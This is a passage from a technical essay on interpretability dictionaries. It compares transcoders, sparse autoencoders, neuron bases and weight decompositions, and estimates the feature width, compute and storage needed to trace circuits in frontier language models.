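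The team replaced one MLP's output with the dictionary's prediction and measured how much the language model's loss rose at different values of L0. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, the team tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so a better-tuned SAE might have closed the gap.

They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. Later work cited by Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features scored better than SAE features on automated tests of interpretability.

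Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, without testing it, that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a more promising basis for attribution graphs than transcoders, because they take less compute and learn fewer neuron features. Gemma Scope 2 includes both kinds of dictionary at every layer, so others could test this idea on models with up to 27B parameters.

Dunefsky and Chlenski compared transcoders with SAEs. Their result doesn't show how a transcoder's own error changes with model size, because the three models have different losses and the team studied only one layer of each.

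### The missing comparison

Larger models probably have more error at a fixed width, because OpenAI found this for SAEs and because a dictionary of fixed width has less room for features other than neurons as the model grows. But the results on open transcoders don't show how large the effect is. CLTs with a little over a million features have a similar FVU on Llama 3.2 1B (20% to 30%) and Qwen3-8B (27%), which is about eight times as large, but L0, training data and training length also differ. Lindsey and colleagues found similar relationships between error, L0 and replacement score on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, but these models cover only the lower end of the size range.

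Nobody appears to have published error-node shares for transcoders of the same width and L0 across the Gemma 3 models, although the necessary weights are public. A fair test would use transcoders without skip connections, calculate the scores before pruning, and use prompts on which all five models predict the same correct token with similar confidence. Otherwise, the comparison would exclude the larger models from many easy prompts because they were too confident, and the smaller models from the hard prompts because they got them wrong.

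Transcoders with the same label can differ in L0, because Google uses "small" for anything from 10 to 20 active features. If Zhuo and colleagues' results also hold for these transcoders, going from 10 to 20 active features cuts error by about 9%, nearly as much as doubling the width does. Each transcoder's configuration file gives its exact L0, so researchers could correct for the difference.

Reporting completeness as well as the replacement score would be important, since the largest model has more than three times as many layers as the smallest. If completeness fell as the models grew, the transcoders would be missing more at each step, and wider dictionaries might help. If completeness held steady while the replacement score fell, longer paths would be the more likely cause, and shortening them with CLTs might help more than widening the dictionaries.

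## Neurons and weight components as replacements for wide dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski published replacement scores for four of the Gemma 3 models in an appendix to their study of neurons. They used Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,144 features per layer and built up to 200 attribution graphs for each model. The error-node share rose from 38% on the 1B model to 51% on the 27B model.

| Subject model | Layers | L0, two-thirds of the way through | Median replacement score | Error-node share |
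|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 45 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 47 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 47 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 41 | 0.49 | 51% |

The fixed width may not have caused the drop. If completeness were the same for every model, paths 1.5 times as long would account for all of it, and the 27B model has 2.4 times as many layers as the 1B model. The larger models' prompts were probably also harder, because the team kept only those where the model's top answer was correct but had a probability below about 0.82.

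An alternative to widening the dictionary is to use parts that the subject model already has, either its neurons or small pieces of its weight matrices. With every part active, these reproduce the model almost exactly, so the error comes from leaving parts out to keep the explanation short. The important quantity is then how many parts have to stay active on each token.

### Turning an MLP into a narrow transcoder

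Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a circuit-tracing method on neurons. To compare neurons with transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski set all but the $k$ most active neurons in each layer to zero on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128.

The models they studied have *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input $x$:

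$$a=\sigma(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\qquad u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly

$$a\approx g\,u=\tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when $x$ lies along the sum of the two weight vectors and strongly negative when $x$ lies along their difference. The team therefore counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate features, each with its own encoder direction.

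On Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cause is the normalisation step Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. This step rescales the pruned output to roughly the usual length, so if the pruned output points more than 60 degrees away from the full output, the error vector is longer than the full output.

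The team therefore added a trained linear map:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} a_i\,w_{\text{down},i}+b$$

The map changes the direction each neuron writes to, but each neuron still writes to only one, so the neurons can still serve as graph nodes. Training used about 160 million tokens and had two objectives, to match each MLP's output and the original model's predictions.

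### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

The corrected neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, despite a higher FVU. At matched L0, the same was true of other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding a skip connection from the MLP's input closed much or all of the gap in FVU but didn't improve KL divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions, which standard transcoder training does not use. A similar objective cut KL divergence by about 40% in Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders, so a fairer test would give both methods the same extra training.

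Over 30 prompts, Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher graph replacement scores than neurons at an L0 between 10 and 100, but the TopK transcoders in the comparison did not. A neuron graph can therefore have a larger error-node share even when the neurons predict the model's output better. This may be because the score uses absolute values, so thousands of weakly active neurons that largely cancel out in the prediction still count as error when pruning removes them.

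Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that, at a given level of sparsity, neurons had higher reconstruction error and higher KL than both PLTs and CLTs. The main difference from Shabalin and Piotrowski's study is that Ameisen's neurons had no trained correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B before they added the linear map, so the choice of subject model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies also agree on reconstruction error, which is still higher for neurons with only the linear map.

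### What a wider transcoder adds to the neurons

Neurons could replace a wide dictionary more easily if the dictionary's other features were arbitrary. To test whether they are, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, and the researchers counted the features that appeared in both.

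| Width (one layer) | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share of activations from features found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

Making the dictionary 32 times wider little more than doubled the number of repeatable features. In the dictionary with 1 million features, about 22,000 were repeatable, close to the 20,480 that the layer's neurons provide, counting each neuron's two sides separately. The extra width may still lower the reconstruction error, but mostly through features that another run wouldn't find.

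The result depends on how the transcoder is trained. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 repeatable features, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. The paper doesn't explain what the remaining repeatable features are. Anthropic's CLTs also use JumpReLU, so the table may understate how much those CLTs gain from wider dictionaries.

The team also found that the transcoder's Jacobian (its response to small changes in the input) had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the MLP at the same layer. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders. This suggests that the non-neuron features help match the layer's output without copying how the layer computes it, at least for small changes in the input.

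Wide dictionaries have an advantage on specific concepts. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and picked the best feature for detecting each one. For 76% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen Gemma Scope feature contained the pair. The figure for neurons was close to zero. On 113 broader tasks, such as classifying sentiment, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

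Neurons may be enough to represent broad properties, but a graph that needs a single node for a particular phrase still requires a dictionary. A neuron graph might represent the phrase with several neurons, which would add nodes without necessarily increasing the error.

### Splitting the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers mostly at Goodfire split each of the model's weight matrices into smaller units:

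$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each *subcomponent* $u_cv_c^{\top}$ reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output, much like a transcoder feature. Unlike a transcoder feature, it is a piece of the original matrix, and the MLP still applies its own nonlinearity between matrices. The matrix $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

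A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is partly or fully switched off. Switching them all off together could miss two subcomponents that cancel out, where removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. Training therefore tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

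The decomposition covers a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers, which transcoders do not cover. Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents stayed in use, and about 205 were active per token on average.

When run on only the important subcomponents, the model had the same loss as the original did after 8% to 12% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI got 10% on the same measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction. The models are too different for a close comparison, but by this measure the small model still loses a lot of performance.

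The subcomponents marked as unimportant are not always safe to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every such search.

Adding subcomponents caused much less splitting than widening transcoders did. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a PLT eight times as wide. When the number of subcomponents was increased eightfold, 2.7% had more than one close match. But the subcomponents were less repeatable across random seeds. The average similarity between best matches was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for PLTs trained in the usual way.

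### Three ways to test the same replacement

The researchers replaced all four MLPs and compared the rise in loss at equal sparsity. Sparsity is hard to compare across these methods because a CLT feature writes to several layers and an MLP has two weight matrices to decompose, so they measured it as active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and active parameters. The weight decomposition raised the loss less than PLTs and CLTs did under all three measures.

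However, the decomposition was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each MLP's output. The decomposition no longer had a consistent lead when compared with control transcoders trained end to end on the final output.

The team trained these transcoders under each of the three protocols introduced earlier (clean-input, error-propagating and single-layer) and tested them under all three.

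| Replacement for all four MLPs | Rise in loss, clean-input test | Rise in loss, error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained on clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs trained on propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The original model's loss is 2.71, so a rise of 3 is a severe failure. CLTs showed the same pattern. An end-to-end transcoder only has to get the final output right, so its layers can depend on one another's errors. A later layer may learn to correct an error that an earlier layer always makes, and this correction does harm when the error is absent.

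The PLTs trained one layer at a time show how errors add up without such corrections. Replacing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer increase would be 0.52 to 0.76. If the ends of the two ranges come from the same transcoders, replacing every layer raised the loss by about 8% to 30% more than the sum of the separate replacements. In that case, most of the increase in this model is the sum of the single-layer effects. The excess could be much larger in a deeper model, where errors can compound across more layers.

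Attribution graphs are closest to the clean-input case, because the error nodes restore the true residual stream before every encoder. A graph can therefore have a small error-node share even if the replacement model works badly when it runs on its own. Anthropic let errors propagate when it measured the 50% match on the top token.

These results are also a reason for caution about the corrected neurons. Their linear maps were trained together on the model's predictions, so they too could have learned to offset one another's errors. Testing the neurons under all three protocols would show whether their low KL depends on this offsetting.

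### How many neurons larger models need

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (late 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire also proposes studying neurons directly instead of training dictionaries to reconstruct a model's activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron sides have one main function and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored.

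Those few per cent are a share of neurons, so they can't be compared with an error-node share of 40% or 50%. Even if someone could explain every neuron, a graph small enough to read would have to leave most of them out.

Some evidence suggests that the omitted neurons matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A short list of neurons could therefore miss much of how the model recalls a fact, even if each neuron on it is easy to interpret.

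In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how removing neuron activations affects the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. This left 320 neurons per layer for each token, plus the shared expert, which is always active and was left intact.

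*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how this changes with model size. For each model, it measured how many neurons have to stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the 270M model to 21.5% in the 27B model, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
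|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

If the number grows as a power of the parameter count, the exponent is about 0.66 for Gemma 3, 0.57 for Qwen3 and 0.24 for Granite. The number rises with model size in all four families, but the families differ too much to give one rule for a frontier model.

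For Gemma 3 27B, the total is about 4,600 neurons per layer, over 100 times the L0 of the transcoder in the first table. The transcoder probably raises the loss by much more than 2.9%, so the two numbers aren't for the same accuracy. The neurons in this test also had no trained correction, and such a correction made a large difference to Shabalin and Piotrowski's results. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone could read a graph with thousands of neurons per layer on every token.

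Shabalin and Piotrowski compared corrected neurons with transcoders in dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, while the weight decomposition has been applied only to models with up to 67 million. Neurons may compare even better with transcoders in mixture-of-experts models, because these models have so many neurons. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons in each layer, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has slightly less than one feature for each side of each neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder at one layer of this model, its features matched only 26% of the neurons.

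## What width a frontier model would need, and what it would cost

An accurate replacement built from a model's own neurons keeps thousands of them active in every layer, which is too many for a readable graph, so a wide dictionary is still needed. Nobody has published one wide enough for a frontier model, so the figures in this section are estimates extrapolated from smaller runs by factors of 20 or more. Under mid-range assumptions, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error to the level of Anthropic's small research model would take about a billion features. Training a dictionary that wide for a model with 100 layers would take about 20 times as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024.

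### Choosing a target

Researchers haven't agreed on an acceptable error-node share, so this estimate uses two target replacement scores, 0.6 and 0.8, which leave error-node shares of 40% and 20%. Anthropic's small-model CLT scored about 0.6 on its example prompt. If the replacement score is roughly completeness raised to the power of the average path length, each target limits how much of a node's input can come from error nodes.

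| Target replacement score | Error-node share | Error input allowed, 2.3-step paths | Error input allowed, 4.7-step paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 9% | 5% |

The 2.3 steps come from the small-model example, and the 4.7 steps are the rough upper estimate for Qwen3-8B.

### From Haiku's error to a width

Haiku's largest CLT left 21.7% of the variance unexplained with 30 million features in total, while the small model's left 11.5%. If the same error gives about the same graph score in both models, Haiku's CLT would have to reach 11.5% to meet the first target. With an error that falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ and has no floor, the total width for this is

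$$n = 30\text{ million}\times\left(\frac{21.7}{11.5}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The second target is much harder to reach, because halving the weight of the error nodes means cutting the squared error to a quarter of its current value, or about 2.9%. Even that would raise the small model's example score only to about 0.76.

| Width exponent | Widening to reach 11.5% | Total features at 11.5% | Total features at 2.9% |
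|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 53× | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion |
| 0.18 | 34× | 1.0 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| 0.22 | 18× | 540 million | 290 billion |

The first exponent comes from CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B. The other two come from SAEs that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's residual stream, with 50 and 128 active features, and may not hold for transcoders.

Using those two exponents without their error floor is also optimistic. A plain power law gives an exponent of 0.10 for GPT-4, and at that exponent, reaching 11.5% reconstruction error would take 17 billion features.

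The table depends on several other assumptions:

- The fall in error continues at the same rate over a widening of 18 to 53 times.
- Haiku's L0 stays at 235, so all of the improvement comes from width.
- The fine-tuning data in Haiku's training mix didn't cause much of its higher error. If it did, extra width may not close the gap.
- Paths stay as short as in the small model. If they are twice as long, a score of 0.6 needs roughly the widths in the last column.

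Haiku is also the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and a larger model would probably need more features. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with 32,000 features near the middle of three Qwen 3 models, using the same number of tokens for each. The lowest error was 20.4% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 25.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model. If error falls as width to the power −0.18, the 8-billion-parameter model would need a dictionary 3.6 times as wide to match the smaller model's error.

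If the same trend held for CLTs, a model ten times the size of Haiku would need about 6.6 times the width, or roughly 7 billion features. This estimate extrapolates far from a comparison of two models' residual streams, so it gives only a weak indication of the effect's direction and rough size. Still, it suggests that a billion features is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

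Letting more features fire would reduce the width needed. In Zhuo and colleagues' runs, error fell as $k^{-0.13}$ when they raised $k$, the number of active features per layer, from 5 to 20. If this holds for Haiku, quadrupling L0 to 940 would cut the width in the first row from 1.6 billion features to about 520 million. Training would take much less compute, but every unpruned graph would have four times as many feature nodes.

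### When no width is enough

If reconstruction error has a floor, no dictionary might be wide enough to reach 11.5%. If Haiku's 235 active features are spread evenly over the layers, around 120 contribute to each MLP output. The closest match in OpenAI's law is $k=128$, where the floor is 18%. If Haiku had the same floor, no dictionary could reach 11.5% at that sparsity. Lowering the floor to 11.5% by raising $k$ alone would take about 20,000 active features, which is far outside the range where the law applies and hardly sparse.

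The floor could also be as low as 0.09, the value in Gao and colleagues' compute fit. The reducible part of Haiku's error would then have to shrink from 12.7 to 2.5 percentage points, which would take about 48 billion features if the exponent is 0.22, or about 250 billion if it is 0.18. The second target of 2.9% would still be impossible because it is below the floor.

### Undertraining can look like a floor

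A wide dictionary trained on too little data has a higher error than it would with enough data, which flattens the curve of error against width. Koriagin and colleagues' main experiment shows how large this effect can be. They trained 96 SAEs with an average of 32 active features at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using four widths, three training budgets and eight amounts of distinct data. The table gives the lowest error for each width and budget, converted from explained variance.

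| Width (one layer) | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 36.1% | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| 32,000 | 33.9% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| 64,000 | 33.5% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| 128,000 | 32.7% | 28.9% | 28.0% |

Going from 32,000 to 64,000 features lowered the error by only 0.4 percentage points at the smallest training budget, but by 2.2 points with ten times as much training. The small gain at the smallest budget is therefore not good evidence that the error was close to a floor. A plain power law through the narrowest and widest dictionaries has an exponent of 0.05 at the smallest budget and 0.10 at the largest.

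Undertraining may also affect the exponent of 0.16 for CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues trained every width on 3.2 billion tokens, which they chose because the loss had levelled off by then. If their widest CLTs were still slightly undertrained, the true exponent is higher and the estimated widths are too large.

To separate the two effects, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a law with one term for width and one for data. With $w$ for the width in thousands of features and $N_{\text{eff}}$ for the effective amount of training data in millions of activations, it is

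$$\text{error}=0.24+0.328\,w^{-0.486}+0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

For 128,000 features trained on 128 million fresh tokens, the data term adds 4.3 points of error and the width term adds 3.1. With 1.28 billion tokens, the data term drops to 1.4.

A floor of 0.24 remains even after the law accounts for limited data, so undertraining doesn't explain all of the flattening in this experiment. The floor is close to the 0.20 that OpenAI's law gives for the same number of active features. But the width exponent is 0.49 in Koriagin and colleagues' law and 0.16 in OpenAI's, so the two differ widely when extrapolated. A dictionary of a million features would be within about a point of the floor under the first law, but still 16 points above it under the second. An eightfold range of widths is too narrow to determine a floor and an exponent separately, and the subject models differ too.

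### How much of the data has to be new

The experiment also tested how far researchers can reuse stored activations. Koriagin and colleagues held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct, from all of them down to one in 128. Error fell quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. With the largest budget, a dictionary of 16,000 features needed 20 million distinct activations to come within half a point of the best error. Each doubling of width roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed, up to 160 million for 128,000 features, or about 1,250 per feature.

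The law handles reuse through the effective amount of data. If $U$ distinct activations each get $R$ repeats after the first pass,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how many repeats are useful. A repeat is almost as good as new data while $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, but further repeats add almost nothing once $R$ is much larger. The fitted $R^*$ falls by about 31% with each doubling of width, from 24 at 16,000 features to 8 at 128,000, so wider dictionaries benefit less from each repeat.

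Reusing activations may be riskier for circuit tracing than the average error indicates. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million independent activations, and repeating the set cannot add it. Its absence would barely change the average error. A data set could therefore pass a test based on average error while lacking many of the rare features that may be the reason for building a billion-feature dictionary.

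### The cost of training a CLT

The training cost follows from the number of parameters. With $L$ layers, a CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of about $L/2$ decoder vectors, each as long as the residual stream, $d$. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For $n$ features in total and $T$ tokens, this gives

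$$C\approx 6\,T\,n\,d\left(1+\frac{L}{2}\right)$$

Ameisen and colleagues published compute estimates for CLTs on two Gemma 2 models, which the formula reproduces to within 3%.

| Subject model | Layers | Residual stream | Features, all layers | Tokens | Operations, formula | Operations, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.9\times10^{20}$ | $3.8\times10^{20}$ |
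| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | $7.1\times10^{21}$ | $6.9\times10^{21}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 155 billion | $9.8\times10^{26}$ | – |
| Hypothetical model | 100 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 155 billion | $7.8\times10^{26}$ | – |

Anthropic estimates that the two Gemma runs would take 210 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, for the 2B model and 3,844 hours for the 9B model. The 9B run would use less than 2% of the compute Google used to train Gemma 2 9B.

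The 155 billion tokens for the two large models are scaled up from Haiku's run of 16 billion. A dictionary with a billion features is 33 times as wide as Haiku's, and OpenAI found that the tokens needed for convergence grow as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. If tokens had to grow in proportion to width, as they might for rare features, the run would need about 530 billion tokens and 3.4 times as much compute.

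Meta reported using about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training a billion-feature CLT for the hypothetical model would take about 26 times as many. Companies rarely publish the training compute of their current models, but even if the hypothetical model took ten times as much compute to train as Llama, its CLT would take more than twice as much as the model itself.

For comparison, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the original Gemma Scope, which included hundreds of SAEs on several models, used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Interpretability researchers have therefore used a sizeable fraction of a model's training compute before, but nothing close to several times that compute.

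At the 50% efficiency Anthropic assumes, the CLT for the hypothetical model would take about 430 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $860 million.

Actual runs have been less efficient. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, whereas the formula gives about 19 at 50% efficiency. A frontier run as inefficient as theirs would cost about $6 billion. A lab would presumably optimise a run of that size more carefully, so this figure is pessimistic.

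Reducing the error further takes far more compute, because wider dictionaries also need more tokens. If compute grows as $n^{1.65}$ and error falls as $n^{-0.18}$, ten times as much compute lowers the error by only about 22%. The second target, which requires 2.3 trillion features, would take roughly 330,000 times as much compute as the first.

### Memory and storage

A CLT with a billion features for the hypothetical model has about 840 trillion parameters, or 1.7 petabytes at two bytes each. The weights alone would fill about 21,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The standard optimiser stores at least two more numbers for every parameter, so training would need at least about 63,000 H100s. With that many chips at 50% efficiency, training would take over nine months.

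The chips would also spend much of their time exchanging data. Ameisen and colleagues note that in their set-up, a CLT uses the same number of operations per chip as a set of per-layer transcoders, but multiplies the network bandwidth by the number of layers. For a 100-layer model, that means 100 times the bandwidth, which could easily become the bottleneck.

The training data takes up even more space than the weights. Training a CLT requires the input and output of every MLP, which take up about 6.6 megabytes per token for this model. Storing them for all 155 billion tokens would take about 1,000 petabytes. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for all of Gemma Scope 2.

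Reusing data would reduce the storage needed. A billion features over 100 layers is 10 million per layer, so at 1,250 distinct activations per feature, about 12.5 billion tokens might be enough. Their activations would take up 82 petabytes, and each token would appear about 12 times in training. This estimate extrapolates a pattern from dictionaries of up to 128,000 features to ones about 80 times as large, and assumes that the pattern holds for transcoders.

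Compression could reduce storage further, but it would make the stored activations less accurate. Draye and colleagues shrank theirs by a factor of up to 3.6 by rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result, and they report that this introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error. If that is a squared error, it is larger than the 11.5% total error that the dictionary is supposed to reach. If it measures the length of the error vector, the squared error is about 1.6%, which would matter much less.

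### Using only the active features

The largest potential saving comes from looking up only the decoder vectors of active features. Almost every feature is inactive on a given token, so this avoids nearly all of the decoder's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it could cut the total operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 50 for the hypothetical model. Its CLT would then take about $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations, less than half of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, and cost about $17 million.

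Measured reductions in training time are much smaller so far. Zhuo and colleagues implemented this for their CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and trained it 2.9 times as fast, although by their own count the arithmetic operations fell about 56-fold. Their count for the ordinary version is higher than the formula's because they run the decoder a second time to revive dead features. The remaining time goes to the encoder, memory access and communication, which don't shrink nearly as much.

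If the steps they timed are typical of the whole run, their 1.2-million-feature CLT took about 4,900 GPU-hours and would have taken about 14,000 without the change. They still give the cost of each run as a reason for not training larger CLTs. For the hypothetical model, the same 2.9-fold saving would reduce the $860 million to about $300 million.

Skipping inactive features is easiest with TopK, because the number of active ones is fixed. With JumpReLU, the number varies, and Anthropic's training method also sends a signal to features that didn't fire. Ameisen and colleagues thought this signal might not be important, but had not tested training without it. Draye and colleagues skip inactive features with JumpReLU, but only once enough features are inactive. In their tests, looking up only the active features became faster than computing with the whole dictionary below an L0 of about 20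 for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the residual stream, and about 100 for one 32 times as wide.

JumpReLU may also waste more of the dictionary. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, 41% of features were dead with JumpReLU and 3% with their TopK method. At the JumpReLU rate, a dictionary would need a total width of about 1.7 billion to have a billion live features.

### Routing tokens to smaller dictionaries

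Even when a program skips inactive features, it has to compute every feature's input to find out which ones should fire. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by splitting the SAE into smaller ones, called experts. A small network, the router, chooses one expert for each activation. With $N$ experts of equal size, each token takes about $1/N$ of the computation.

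On GPT-2 small's residual stream, these Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. They needed more features to do so, partly because experts can't share them. If two experts both process text about France, each needs its own France feature. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of features had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in ordinary SAEs. These duplicates could also make circuits harder to trace.

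The results were much worse on MLP outputs, which are what transcoders have to predict. Using eight experts at the same width raised error from 21.8% to 26.7% at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and from 12.3% to 18.1% at layer 4. With an exponent of 0.18, offsetting these increases takes about 3 times the width at layer 8 and nearly 9 times at layer 4, which is enough to cancel the eightfold saving there. Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs, not transcoders, so a Switch transcoder could do better or worse.

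### Fewer or cheaper decoder vectors

Most of a CLT's parameters are decoder vectors, about 50 for each feature in a 100-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but hadn't tried, giving each feature a single decoder vector and learning one linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all features. For the hypothetical model, this would cut the number of parameters by a factor of about 25, to 34 trillion, and reduce the weights from 1.7 petabytes to 68 terabytes. It would work only if features change in similar ways from layer to layer, and a feature's output to a later layer could no longer be unrelated to its decoder vector.

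Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) avoid the extra decoder vectors. A billion features would take about $3\times10^{25}$ operations, also 25 times fewer than a CLT would need. But Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs need many more features in total to perform as well as CLTs, which cancels much or all of the reduction in compute.

Training should be shorter if it starts from features that single-layer dictionaries have already learned, as in Gemma Scope 2, but there is no measured speedup to include in the estimate. A dictionary for a single subject, like the medical SAEs for Gemma 2, could be narrower, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to trace a model's behavior on any subject.

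### Labelling a billion features

Researchers also have to work out what the features mean, usually by having a language model describe each one from examples of text that activate it. Assuming 2,000 tokens per feature and a price of $1 per million tokens, labelling a billion features would cost about $2 million. This is small compared with the cost of training, but labelling can still take a while. Neuronpedia, which hosts the features McDougall and colleagues released on 19 December 2025, expected to finish generating labels by 26 January.

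Finding examples of rare features requires searching more text. Draye and colleagues describe collecting the strongest activations from a stream of about 10 million tokens. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet holds, a layer with 10 million live features would have some that fire only about once in that stream. Finding 20 examples of each would take around 200 million tokens, still a tiny fraction of the training compute.

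Researchers could also skip most of the labelling. A graph contains only features that fire on its prompt, and pruning removes about nine in ten of those. A lab that labels features only when they appear in a graph would pay to label a few hundred at a time, but it couldn't search the dictionary for a concept in advance.

The accuracy of the labels is a bigger problem than their price. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels on two-digit addition, where they could see exactly which sums activate each feature, and found they had made numerous mistakes when working from text examples alone. For instance, they had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They expect the problem to be much worse for something like refusals, where a dictionary might contain dozens of slightly different features and there are no known answers to check the labels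 against. Wider dictionaries make the differences between features even smaller.

### Splitting and absorption

The width estimate counts all features as equally useful to a reader, but feature splitting will make many of them less useful. Haiku's "during" features were already narrow at 30 million features, and at a billion, two prompts that use the same mechanism might share few features.

A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. This feature is inactive on a prompt about New York, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't treating New York as a US city. The reconstruction error may still be low, because the specific New York feature can supply what the general feature leaves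 out.

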